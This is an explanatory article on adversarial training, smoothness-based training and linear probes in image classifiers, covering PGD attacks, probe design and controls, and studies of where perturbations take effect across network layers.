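# Adversarial training and the information in deep layers: what linear probes show

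## What are adversarial training, smoothness training and linear probes?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their inputs. At every training step, an algorithm searches for the changes that would increase the network's error most, and the network then learns from the altered inputs. Smoothness training has the same goal, but it limits how fast the network's output or internal features change as the input changes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the activations inside a trained network to find out what information can be read from them. Most research that combines the three is on image classifiers.

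### Layers and representations

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and outputs a score for each class. It computes these scores through a sequence of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using learned weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on the result. The vector of numbers that a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input. Each representation is a point in a high-dimensional space, where images with similar representations lie close together.

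ResNet-50, a widely used network, is usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The input is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers. After sixteen blocks of layers, the image has become a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The network averages these over the grid to get a vector of 2,048 numbers. The last layer turns that vector into 1,000 class scores, each a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant.

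Here, "deep" layers are the last few, near the output, including the penultimate layer, whose representation feeds the final classifier. That classifier is linear, so it can only draw flat boundaries, and the layers before it must represent the images so that such boundaries separate the classes.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described these perturbations systematically in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a class of their choosing. They found one for every image and network they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

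Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label. The direction of the change evidently matters much more than its size. Many of the perturbed images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so the weakness is not specific to one training run.

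The perturbation budget, written ε, defines how small a perturbation must be by setting the largest change allowed under a stated norm. The usual choice for images is the maximum norm, which allows every value to change at once, each by at most ε. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The standard budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, is 8/255, which is eight of those levels or about 3% of the range. On ImageNet the standard is 4/255. Some experiments instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, often to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 would exceed that budget, because the perturbation would have a Euclidean length of about 1.7.

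*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributes the large effect of tiny input changes to networks behaving too much like linear functions. In a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, a tiny shift in each input adds up to a large shift in the total if every shift pushes the total in the same direction. The paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, exploits this. It computes the gradient of the loss (the measure of the network's error) with respect to every pixel value, then moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. One step was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, classified an image.

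### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones. It became the standard attack after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) based its training method on PGD. With a maximum-norm budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point near the image, by adding to each value a random number between −ε and ε.
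2. Hold the network's weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, using the image's true label.
3. Move every value by a small step α, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection. Clip anything below 0 or above 255.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

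In symbols, with x_t the image after t rounds, y its label, θ the weights, L the loss and Π the projection:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

Projected gradient descent increases the loss by descending on its negative. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two pixel levels each, limiting the total change to eight levels per pixel.

PGD searches for the most damaging perturbation but can miss it. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out a rare, worse perturbation within the allowed range. Attacks with more steps did lower accuracy further. Their CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate under the one-step attack, 50.0%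 under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, is therefore an upper bound on a network's true robustness. Researchers now mostly measure it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) recounts that when AutoAttack's inventors re-tested 49 published defences, robust accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, and more than 30 percentage points lower in eight.

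### The adversarial training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean inputs small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small, where the worst case ranges over every perturbation δ within the budget:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. The outer minimum is the training problem.

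Each training step runs PGD on every image in a labelled batch, using the current network. The perturbed images replace the originals but keep their labels, and an ordinary gradient step then updates the weights to reduce the loss on them. PGD starts afresh the next time an image comes up because the network has changed. With seven attack steps, each training step needs roughly eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Some recipes also train on the clean images. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), for instance, weights the clean and perturbed losses equally.

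Adversarial training computes the gradient for the outer problem by treating the perturbed image as a fixed input, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that this gradient is correct when the function is smooth and the worst perturbation is found exactly. Neither condition holds for real networks, so the case for the method rests on the steady fall in worst-case loss seen in practice.

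Adversarial training can fail if the attack is too weak or the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step attack at large budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks that classified digits well after ordinary training sometimes predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

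Larger networks avoid that collapse but still lose some accuracy on clean images. The wide network in the 2017 experiments reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Methods have improved a good deal since. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports 93.17% clean accuracy and 67.86% under AutoAttack at 8/255 for WideResNet-28-10, a common convolutional network. The training method adds 20 million synthetic images and an extra training signal from an image-generating model. The same architecture reaches 96.0% with ordinary training, according to reference figures collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), but strong attacks can reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to nearly zero.

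A gap of about three points is fairly small. Among the 41 robust CIFAR-10 models at this budget that Bunzel could match to an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.9 points. The reference figures come from published papers and model collections that used different training recipes, so the average is a rough guide to how much clean accuracy drops when a network is made robust.

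### Smoothness-based training

Smoothness training aims to stop small input changes from having large effects, by penalising or constraining how strongly the network magnifies differences between inputs. The largest such magnification is the network's Lipschitz constant, and a reliable bound on it limits the effect of every attack, including attacks not yet invented. Computing the constant exactly is intractable even for two-layer networks, so practical methods approximate it. Khan and colleagues, for example, add random noise to training images and penalise the network wherever its features move too far in response. This takes much less computation than PGD, but sampling can miss violations, so it does not guarantee a bound. They also point out that smoothness alone is useless, because the smoothest possible network gives the same output for every input. Smoothness training and adversarial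 training overlap. TRADES, a popular method introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), trains for accuracy on clean images and adds a second term that pushes the decision boundary away from them. To do this, it searches for a perturbation, as adversarial training does, and then shrinks the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (2020) describes this as promoting smoothness.

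### Linear probes

Accuracy measures only a network's final answers. If clean accuracy falls after robust training, the deep layers may contain less information about the class, or the final classifier may use that information less effectively. We have to examine the layers themselves to tell which has happened.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed testing how well a linear classifier, called a probe, can predict labels from one layer of a trained network. The researcher freezes the network's weights, runs labelled images through it and records the representation h that the chosen layer produces for each image. The probe computes class probabilities softmax(Wh + b), and training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector b. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on images it has not seen. Alain and Bengio suggest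 thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points in the model. The fitting problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Early layers can have millions of activations, and for these they kept a random subset or averaged over positions in the image.

A high score means that the class is linearly accessible at that layer. A low score is harder to interpret, since the layer may still contain the information in a form that no linear classifier can use.

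The accuracy of a probe on a robust network depends on whether it is measured on unmodified test images (clean probe accuracy) or perturbed ones (perturbed probe accuracy). Perturbed probe accuracy also depends on whether the attack targeted the network's output or the probe, and on whether the probe was trained on clean or perturbed representations. A perturbation that PGD computes against the network's output may not be the worst one for a probe on a middle layer, so results from different set-ups are not interchangeable.

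### How class information changes with depth

Alain and Bengio found that in ordinarily trained networks, linear probes predict labels more accurately from deeper layers. They probed ResNet-50 at its input and after each of its sixteen blocks. The probes' error rate on ImageNet was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one point. Training directly pushes only the last layer to separate the classes linearly, so the steady improvement in earlier layers is a by-product.

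The result can look paradoxical because no layer can add information about the image. Each layer works only from the previous layer's output, but it can put that information in a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph. Some of the improvement does not even require training. In a small digit classifier with random weights, the layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

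Later work suggests that probe accuracy rises with depth most reliably for the task and kind of image that the network was trained on. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, probed a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on eleven datasets. When they first fine-tuned the network on the dataset being probed, the last layers gave the best probe accuracy. Without fine-tuning, the last layers got worse as the images differed more from those in the original training set, and middle layers overtook them. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, saw a similar pattern in a larger set of vision models. They trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on blurred or noisy ones, and the best layer came earlier in the network as the corruption got heavier.

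Blurred and noisy images are not adversarial but, like adversarially perturbed images, they are inputs that an ordinarily trained network has not seen in training. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports that clean and perturbed images have markedly different representations in such networks, but very similar ones in adversarially trained networks. The deep layers of an adversarially trained network might produce this similarity by keeping everything useful about the clean image and extending it to the perturbed one, or by discarding detail from both. The question is therefore whether robust training weakens the rise in linearly accessible class information with depth, and whether the answer is the same for clean and perturbed inputs.

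## What does a linear probe measure, and what can it not show?

The information present in a layer, the information a linear probe can read from it and the information the network uses can differ a lot. Suppose that a linear probe on the penultimate layer classifies 90% of test images correctly in an ordinarily trained network and 80% in an adversarially trained one. The lower score doesn't show that adversarial training destroyed information about the class, because that information might still be in the layer in a form that no linear classifier can read. Neither score shows how much of the information the network itself uses.

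### Information that is present

The usual measure of what is present is mutual information. It is the number of bits by which knowing the representation H reduces uncertainty about the label Y, written I(Y; H). With ten equally common classes it is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. No layer can increase it, a rule known as the data processing inequality:

I(Y; H_{k+1}) ≤ I(Y; H_k)

The two sides are equal if the layer never maps different inputs to the same output. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Two different sentences almost never produce identical vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

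Image networks have the same problem. If every image in a dataset has a different deep representation, the deep layer has lost no information about which image went in, however scrambled its contents are. Mutual information would then be the same for a good network, a bad one and an untrained one, so we can't use it to find out what robust training has done.

### Information that a limited reader can use

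Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is reading. First choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Then find the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees the representation, H_V(Y | H), and the lowest it can reach when it sees nothing, H_V(Y | ∅). The difference is the V-information:

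I_V(H → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | H)

This quantity is ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function. A linear probe estimates the version in which V contains only classifiers of the form softmax(Wh + b). Probe accuracy is a cruder measure because it counts only whether the top-scoring class is right.

Xu and colleagues illustrate V-information with encrypted messages. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message increases the usable information, and a network's layers can do the same for a linear classifier. V-information can therefore rise with depth even though mutual information can't. It is also much easier to estimate from samples than mutual information, provided V is not too complex.

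The simplest case is the XOR problem. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal chance and independently of the other. The label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Together the two numbers determine the label, so the full bit of information is present. But whatever a is, the label is 1 half the time, and the same is true for b. Any nonzero weight on either number raises a linear probe's average log loss, so training sets both weights to zero and the probe scores 50%. Some lines would classify three of the four combinations correctly, but no line can classify all four. *Multithreshold Entropy Linear Classifier* (2014) reports that two standard linear methods also reached at most 50% on 100 points scattered around four such corners.

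A quadratic probe, which also receives the product ab, scores 100%, because the label depends only on the product's sign. If the network's next layer computes ab, a linear probe on that layer also scores 100%, double its accuracy on the previous layer, even though the new layer adds no information.

A layer can also make a feature harder to read while keeping it linear. Suppose a single number, +1 or −1, gives the label, and the next layer multiplies it by 0.01. A probe can compensate with a weight 100 times larger. But if Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added after the multiplication, a probe that predicts the label from the sign is right with probability Φ(0.01/0.1) = Φ(0.1), or about 54%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With the same noise added to the original ±1, the probability is Φ(10), or almost 100%.

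An adversary does more damage than noise of the same size. An adversary who can shift a feature by 0.1 in either direction can flip every prediction when the feature is ±0.01, and none when it is ±1. A probe on the smaller feature would have 100% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% on perturbed ones. Clean probe accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how far apart a layer keeps the classes.

### How powerful should a probe be?

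XOR seems to be a reason to use stronger probes. Researchers have debated this mostly in work on language models, where Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued against stronger probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict those tags. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising which word had which tag.

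A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. A high score from a powerful probe may therefore reflect what the probe has learned more than what the representation makes available.

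Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that researchers should use the best probe they can train, because any probe's log loss gives a lower bound on mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They see no real difference between a probe learning the task and a representation containing the information. But by their own argument about BERT, we already know how much information the representation contains. They accept this and suggest that future work should define how easy information is to extract.

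Whether to use a linear or a non-linear probe depends on the layer. The network's final classifier is linear, so a linear probe on the penultimate layer measures what that classifier could have used. Earlier layers feed into non-linear layers, which may be able to extract information that a linear probe misses, such as the XOR of two features. A low linear-probe score on a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that information was lost, unless a small non-linear probe also scores low.

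Memorisation is less of a worry with images than with text. The same words turn up in training and test sentences, but test photographs are new, so memorising the training set doesn't help a probe classify them. A probe with too many inputs can still overfit, which Alain and Bengio gave as a further reason to reduce the number of activations.

### Information that the network uses

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use for its answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. This kind of network keeps a vector for each patch of the image, plus a summary vector that it uses for the final answer. In the last layers, linear probes on the vectors for patches containing shapes predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang replaced those vectors with ones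 from an image with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet swapping the vectors changed the answer. The evidence comes from one network and 20 pairs of artificial images, so it shows that probe accuracy and effect on the answer can differ, but not how often they do.

Another test is to delete what the probe found and see whether the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) says that when researchers first did this with language models in 2021, probe accuracy poorly predicted how much the deleted information mattered.

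An easier check at the penultimate layer is to compare the probe with the network's own final classifier on the same images. If a newly trained probe does much better, the layer contains linearly accessible information that the final classifier does not use.

### Four ways to probe a robust network

The table sets out the four main ways to combine a probe's training images, its test images and the target of the attack.

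| Probe's training images | Test images | Target of the attack | What a high score supports | What a low score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | No attack | The class is linearly accessible in unmodified images | Whether the class is present in a non-linear form |
| Clean | Perturbed | The network's output | The boundaries that separate clean images also separate perturbed ones | Whether the information is gone or lies in other directions |
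| Perturbed | Perturbed | The network's output | Some linear boundary separates the perturbed images by class | Whether a non-linear probe would succeed |
| Clean or perturbed | Perturbed | The probe itself | This probe withstands the strongest attack found | Whether a different probe on the same layer would hold up |

The second and third designs are most useful together. If a probe trained on clean images fails on perturbed ones, but a probe trained on perturbed images succeeds, the attack has moved the class information without erasing it. However, PGD uses the true label to compute a perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. A probe trained on perturbed images might then learn to recognise traces of the attack instead of the object. Perturbing each image towards a randomly chosen class instead reduces this risk.

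In the fourth design, the attacker computes gradients from the probe's loss back through the frozen layers to the pixels. Only this design searches for the perturbation that most harms the probe. As with any attack, the score is only an upper bound on true robustness. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) uses two of the designs on the same kind of network. One experiment attacks the full classifier and measures probes at every layer, and another attacks the probe at a single layer.

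Work on networks trained without labels often mixes the designs. Such a network has no class output to attack, so the attack has to go through the probe. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) reports both a "linear evaluation", with a probe trained on clean images, and a "robust linear evaluation", with a probe trained on images perturbed by up to 8/255 using ten steps of PGD. The choice of training images for the probe can change how methods compare. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021), training the probe on perturbed images made earlier methods much more robust, but only slightly improved the robustness of the paper's own method, whose features already worked well with a probe trained on clean images.

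### Controls

An untrained network with the same architecture gives a baseline, because even random layers can produce features that a probe can use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several studies that found this in language models. The baseline can also show whether a strong probe would get the same result without a trained network. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a network was trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and non-linear probes recovered the state of the board from it much better than linear ones did. On a randomised network, the non-linear probes got about 26% of squares wrong, almost no better than linear ones, so the extra power of the probe can't explain the result by itself.

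Clean accuracy is harder to control for. Robust networks usually classify clean images less well, and a gap in probe accuracy may partly reflect this. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) compares ResNet-18 networks that differ only in their training loss: ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, TRADES and a related method called MART. It uses only images that at least 12 of the networks classify correctly when clean. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the hard images, where robust training may have reduced accuracy the most. Another option is to pick an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy as the robust one. But if robust training lowers clean accuracy by damaging the representation, this matching hides the effect being studied, so it makes sense to report results both with and without it.

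Two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights will give slightly different probe scores, so a one-point gap between a single ordinary network and a single robust one may be chance. Checking this requires training several networks of each kind, because refitting the probe on the same network measures only the variation from fitting the probe.

The last control is the penalty on large probe weights, known as regularisation. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out its effect for probes that predict a number by least squares. Along each independent direction of variation in the layer, the probe's weight is

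w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between that direction and the target, σ² is the direction's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny chance covariance.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model, by predicting people's birth years from their names. The unpenalised probe fitted the data best, with a squared error of 0.07 against 0.25 for a penalised one. They then took the component along each probe's direction from one person and swapped it into another, to see whether the model's answer moved towards the first person's decade. The swap reduced the error from 13.7 to 7.1 with the penalised probe but left it at 13.7 with the unpenalised one, which suggests that the model barely uses the direction found by the better-fitting probe.

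Too strong a penalty can instead make the probe miss information that is present. In the earlier example, reading the feature at ±0.01 takes a weight 100 times larger than at ±1, which makes a squared penalty 10,000 times larger. If robust training changes the scale of the activations, the same λ has a different effect in each network. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the activations to a common variance or by tuning λ separately for each network.

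### Information also falls with depth under ordinary training

Deep layers lose detail about their inputs even when robustness plays no part in training. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer computes each output position from a small patch of its input. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct these patches from the layer's output, using 40,000 patches for fitting and 8,000 for testing. Their measure, recoverability, is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder gets back:

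R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the patches)

This concerns one layer at a time, unlike attempts to reconstruct a whole image from a robust network's deep layers.

In seven of the nine networks, R² fell from close to 1 to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the final layer, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. It fell less in MobileNetV2, from 0.99 to 0.66, and rose at the end in EfficientNet-B0, from 0.49 to 0.79. Where a layer reduces its input to fewer dimensions, these values are lower bounds, because larger decoders recovered more there.

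How much a layer has to compress its input predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues measured compression by counting the directions needed to capture 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches and dividing by the number of output channels. Four ResNet-50 layers with identical dimensions had compression ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and R² values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38 respectively. Training the layer's own weights made less difference. Replacing them with random weights while keeping the inputs the same changed average recoverability by about 0.1 at most, and raised it in 10 of 13 networks.

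The training task also affects R² by changing what reaches the deep layers. In ResNet-18, the last layer's R² was 0.93 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 after training on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The average gap between the two networks barely changed when the probed layers had random weights, so it came from the inputs to those layers. Robust training could also shift R² by changing these inputs, without making any single layer discard more information.

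None of these networks had robust training, so the study gives a baseline. In most ordinary networks, deep layers retain less information than early ones, so finding the same pattern in a robust network doesn't by itself show an effect of robust training. To show one, an experiment has to compare the same layer in ordinary and robust networks with the same architecture.

### Three meanings of representation quality

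Researchers who say that robust training harms or improves a representation may be judging it for any of three purposes. The first is the training task, measured by how well a layer separates the classes the network learned, on clean or perturbed images. The second is other tasks, usually tested by freezing the network and fitting a new probe for different labels or a different dataset. The third is recovery of the input, measured by how accurately a decoder can reconstruct the image or the layer's own input.

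A representation can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. A layer that mapped every photograph of a dog to one point and every photograph of a cat to another would distinguish dogs from cats perfectly, but no probe could find the breed and no decoder could reconstruct the photograph. Raw pixels, by contrast, preserve the whole image, but a linear probe can extract almost no information about the class from them, as Alain and Bengio found with ResNet-50's input.

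## Where do adversarial perturbations take effect in an ordinarily trained network?

An adversarial perturbation to the input grows from the first layers of an ordinarily trained network, but linear probes can usually still recover the correct class until the last few layers. Robust networks have to be compared with this baseline, because if robust training barely raises a middle layer's probe accuracy on perturbed inputs, the ordinary network may have lost little accuracy there.

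### Attacks on the network's output

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan adapted an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, to CIFAR-10. They froze the network and trained a linear probe on the full set of activations at each layer. They then perturbed 128 images, with a budget of 8/255, to make the network's final classifier choose a particular wrong class, and ran every probe on the perturbed images.

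On clean images, probe accuracy rose from layer to layer. On perturbed images, it was only slightly lower, except in the very last layers. The probability that the probes assigned to the attacker's chosen class also stayed low until those layers. If the attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the activations in the middle layers still looked like those for a dog. With only 128 images, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed small drops in accuracy in the early layers, but not large ones.

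Preliminary tests on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, suggest that simple visual concepts behave similarly. The probes tested for properties such as colour and shape in pictures of fruit and vegetables. When an attack turned a lemon into a tomato, the last layer's probe for "sphere" began to detect it, while those in the first and middle layers hardly changed. When the attack turned a lemon into a banana, the probe for "yellow" stayed the same throughout. These are single examples, and the early layers' probes for "sphere" were less accurate even on clean images, so they may have had little accuracy to lose.

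### Attacks on a single layer's probe

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested whether the early and middle layers were robust or the attack wasn't designed to disturb them. They chose five layers, from the first to the last, and for each one perturbed 512 images to fool that layer's probe. Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero in every case, with perturbations still within 8/255. So the resistance of the early and middle layers had depended on the attack's target.

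Attacks on early, middle and late layers each mainly fooled the probes in the same part of the network. Attacks on early layers largely spared the later ones, even though later layers compute everything from earlier ones, probably because the perturbation moved the early representation in directions that mattered to the probe but not to the later layers. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a workshop paper, reports the same effect in the same kind of network. Its title is right about standard attacks, which target the final layer.

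Fort and Lakshminarayanan hoped that it would be hard for a single perturbation to fool all the layers together, so they built a defence that combines the predictions of many layers using a rule that limits the influence of any one of them. On an ordinary ResNet152, the rule preserved some accuracy at perturbation budgets up to 5/255, whereas the last layer alone had lost all of its accuracy by about 3/255. Their full defence also trains the network on several noisy, low-resolution copies of each image.

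The full defence is much weaker than it first appeared. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, then reduced it to 11% with attacks designed for this defence. The rule for combining the layers' predictions had obscured useful gradients, so they computed perturbations against a version that simply averages those predictions and applied them to the real one. They also averaged gradients over many random draws of the noise and ran the attack for longer. The figures come from 100 test images and from a corrected version of the report, because a bug in the first version had let perturbations exceed the budget. Evidently, a perturbation of 8/255 can corrupt the predictions of enough layers at once to make the combined prediction wrong, even in a network built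 to make this difficult.

*Adversarially-robust probes for Deep Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports a more optimistic result. It describes probes whose parameters come directly from the training data, from perturbed versions of that data, or from both. On ordinarily trained networks, such probes could withstand attacks aimed at them significantly better than the network withstood attacks on its own output. If this holds up, ordinary representations contain class information that a well-chosen probe can extract robustly and that the network's own classifier does not use. But results like this depend heavily on the strength of the attack, as the fall from 62% to 11% shows.

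The same concern applies to *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used nearest-class-centre classifiers. These assign an image to the class with the closest mean representation. Under an attack on the output of an ordinary ResNet-20, three middle layers classified more than 35% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A method that relied on those layers whenever an image looked suspicious reached 44%, compared with 5% for the network itself. The attack never targeted the middle layers or the method that used them, though the paper takes the results as a sign of inherent robustness.

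If an attack targeted only the output, a linear probe on an ordinary network's middle layer can still be accurate on the perturbed inputs. High probe accuracy under such an attack therefore does little to distinguish a robust network from an ordinary one.

### Retraining part of a network

Experiments that retrain parts of a network seem to place the weakness at the opposite end. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided VGG and ResNet image classifiers into six consecutive modules. They trained a whole network, either ordinarily or adversarially. Then they reset the modules on one side of a chosen cut-off point and retrained them using the other method, keeping the rest frozen.

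On CIFAR-10, the networks were robust only if their early layers had been adversarially trained. Adversarially retraining just the late layers of an ordinary network didn't make it robust. Retraining the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness and barely changed its clean accuracy. As the cut-off moved through a ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the gains in robustness levelled off after the first seven layers, and the first layer contributed most. On ImageNet, where only ResNet-50 was tested, the middle modules mattered as well. The paper suggests that this is partly because most of the network's parameters are in the higher modules.

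Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, ran similar experiments with a cut-off at every layer. As a control, they compared each mixed network with one retrained in the same way but using only adversarial training, because resetting and retraining layers changes a network even when the kind of training stays the same. The table gives the loss under attack for a ResNet with 17 main convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10. In each row, the first layers are frozen and the later ones were adversarially trained from scratch.

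| Frozen convolutional layers | Loss if the frozen layers had ordinary training | Loss if the frozen layers had adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 1.78 | 1.74 |
| First 9 | 2.39 | 1.77 |
| First 11 | Training failed | 1.90 |

Giving all ten classes equal probability would produce a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. Compared with this baseline, the later layers could compensate almost completely when the first five layers were ordinary. When the first nine were ordinary, the loss was higher than this baseline, and when the first eleven were, the later layers learned nothing.

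The first row is hard to reconcile with the finding that late retraining fails. One possible reason is that Bakiskan and colleagues let the frozen layers keep updating the running averages of mean and variance that many networks use to normalise activations. They did this because they expected training to suffer badly otherwise. They also ran each experiment only once, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

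Robust early layers were not enough by themselves either. When Bakiskan and colleagues kept roughly the first quarter of a robust ResNet and retrained the rest on clean images, the loss under attack was about half that of a fully ordinary network (19.8 against 38.1), but accuracy under attack was no better. The network was less confident in its wrong answers but gave no fewer of them. Retraining just the last block and the final classifier on clean images raised the loss to 5.9, compared with 2.4 in the control. These results support the view that early layers matter most but that ordinary late layers can still remove much of the benefit. This is a weaker claim than Siddiqui and Breuel's, which is that adversarial training of the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness.

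*DeepProv* (2025) describes a method for repairing trained networks one layer at a time. Here too, the largest gains came from early layers. Averaged across models, repairing a single layer gave about 85% of the improvement from repairing all of them.

### How a small early change becomes a wrong answer

The probe results and the retraining results are compatible. The late layers receive information about the image only through the layers before them. If a perturbation makes them produce the wrong answer, its effect must already be present in the middle layers' activations, even when a probe on those activations still predicts the right class.

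Suppose a middle layer contains two numbers. The first, u, is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The second, v, is close to 0 for every clean image, so using it would barely help a probe trained on clean images. The later layers compute u + 50v. Ordinary training does little to discourage the large weight on v, because v hardly varies on clean images. If an attacker perturbs a picture of a dog so that v becomes −0.04, the later layers compute 1 − 2 = −1 and classify it as a cat, while the probe still outputs "dog" because u is still 1.

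In this example, adversarial training of the later layers could fix the problem by shrinking the weight on v. That would be much harder if the early layers had already amplified the perturbation until it swamped u. This is also how Bakiskan and colleagues explain why training fails when too many ordinary layers come first. They measured the growth directly with a perturbation-to-signal ratio. For layer l, with clean input x, perturbation e and representation f_l, it is

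PSR_l = ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x + e)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

The ratio is small at the input. A perturbation of 8/255 gives at most about 6% for an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5. The ratio grew greatly through the layers of the ordinary network, while adversarial training limited its growth. The gap between the two networks widened fastest in the early layers and more slowly after that.

The growth may also be uneven. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares how attacks and harmless image transformations change the representation at each layer, across 12 combinations of dataset and model. Attacks were much more likely to amplify the change beyond the range seen with harmless transformations, and the largest jump between consecutive layers often accounted for most of the total. A probe would detect such a jump only if it moved the representation along a direction the probe uses.

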